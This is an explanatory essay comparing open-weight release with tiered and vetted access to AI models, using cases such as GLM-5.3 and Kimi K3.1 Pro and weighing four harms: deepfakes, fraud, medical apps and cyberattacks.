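Several proposals try to turn that distinction into rules. In 2024 the US agency NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act if the risk grew. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can deal with the risks.

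Toh and Jain propose three tiers. Anyone could download models intended for learning, which would have deliberately limited abilities. Researchers and businesses could use stronger models for exploration, with registration and monitoring for the more capable ones. Only vetted organisations could use the most advanced systems, and nobody could download them. An independent body would assess each system's capability, autonomy, setting of use, purpose and safety record, and assign it to the strictest tier that any of these criteria required.

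That last rule protects against a system that is dangerous in only one of the four respects, but it could also restrict systems with weak capabilities. Toh and Jain place aviation, among other fields, in the top tier. A small model that sorts an airline's maintenance reports might therefore need vetted access, even though a student could freely download a more capable model.

Testing the published version of a model is also not enough, because users can modify it. Toh and Jain accept this and would check whether the safeguards survive attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. For an open-weight model, a tester should also measure what the model can do once the safeguards are gone. Even then, somebody may later combine the model with better software or teach it a skill that the tester never considered.

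If an independent body took three months to assess a model's general abilities, open-weight rivals might catch up before it decided. Developers outside its jurisdiction could also ignore the decision. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A national rule might then restrict domestic defenders while attackers downloaded a foreign model.

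Two Chinese developers have nevertheless taken voluntary steps of this kind. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models. Two weeks is long enough to find an obvious fault in a safeguard but far too short for a hospital that needs nine months to patch its systems.

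Moonshot instead tried to make its model less dangerous before publishing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of tasks, against 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material included.

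DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so by Moonshot's figures Kimi K3.1 Pro did no better than a model attackers could already download. Comparing a model with those already available is a sensible way to judge marginal risk, but the baseline moves. Kimi K3 had scored only 33.3 per cent in the summer. Someone with suitable data could also train the missing skills back into the model.

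### Four harms compared

**Sexual deepfakes.** Restricting a new image model to vetted users would do little to stop someone from making fake nude pictures of a colleague, because he can already download a model that is good enough. Controls on hosted models still matter because popular apps reach people who would never set up a model themselves. The developer can block edits that undress people in photographs, and doesn't need to ask every user for identification to do so. For pictures made with downloaded models, the most useful measures are outside the developer's control, such as quick removal by websites and laws against making or sharing the pictures.

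A fraudster who sends a million e-mails does not need the best model. At the early-2025 prices listed by Solaiman and colleagues, writing a million 300-word messages would have cost about $440 with DeepSeek-V3 and $12,000 with GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a home computer's graphics card catch up with the leading models within a year, so the fraudster may soon be able to run a capable enough model at home without paying for an API.

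An API provider can detect an account that generates thousands of letters posing as the recipients' grandsons, and closing it has little effect on honest users. Vetting everyone who wants help with an e-mail would inconvenience millions of people, and fraudsters could still get the same help free elsewhere. Banks can do more to prevent this fraud by delaying a customer's first large payment to an unfamiliar account, which works whichever model wrote the message.

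Suppose a three-person company sells an app that tells people whether their symptoms need a doctor. The company means no harm and trades under its own name, so written rules are more likely to work on it than on a fraudster. A licence that forbids medical advice might make the company stop, and an API provider's usage policy might make it hire a nurse to review the answers. The provider could see that the app gives medical advice, but not whether the nurse reviews it.

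Denying this company the best models could make its app more dangerous, because the company might use a weaker model that makes more mistakes. Open weights also have an advantage, since the company could keep data about its customers' symptoms on its own servers. A medical regulator that requires evidence of accuracy before the app goes on sale would protect patients under all four arrangements.

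Vetted access is most useful against skilled cyberattacks, because the strongest hosted models are still ahead of open ones and a few months' lead helps defenders who can patch quickly. General API access with strict classifiers offers some of this protection, but the classifiers also block honest testers. Refusing access hinders a criminal group that depends on other people's models more than a state with capable models of its own, which may lose little.

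Restricting access is harder to justify once an open-weight model has the same capability. If GLM-5.3 will write the exploit that Fable 5.2's classifier withholds from the dental clinic's programmer, the block no longer keeps that exploit from attackers, but the programmer still has to use a different model or hire an approved firm. Developers should therefore check their restrictions every few months against what the best open-weight models can do, and loosen any that block only what those models already provide.
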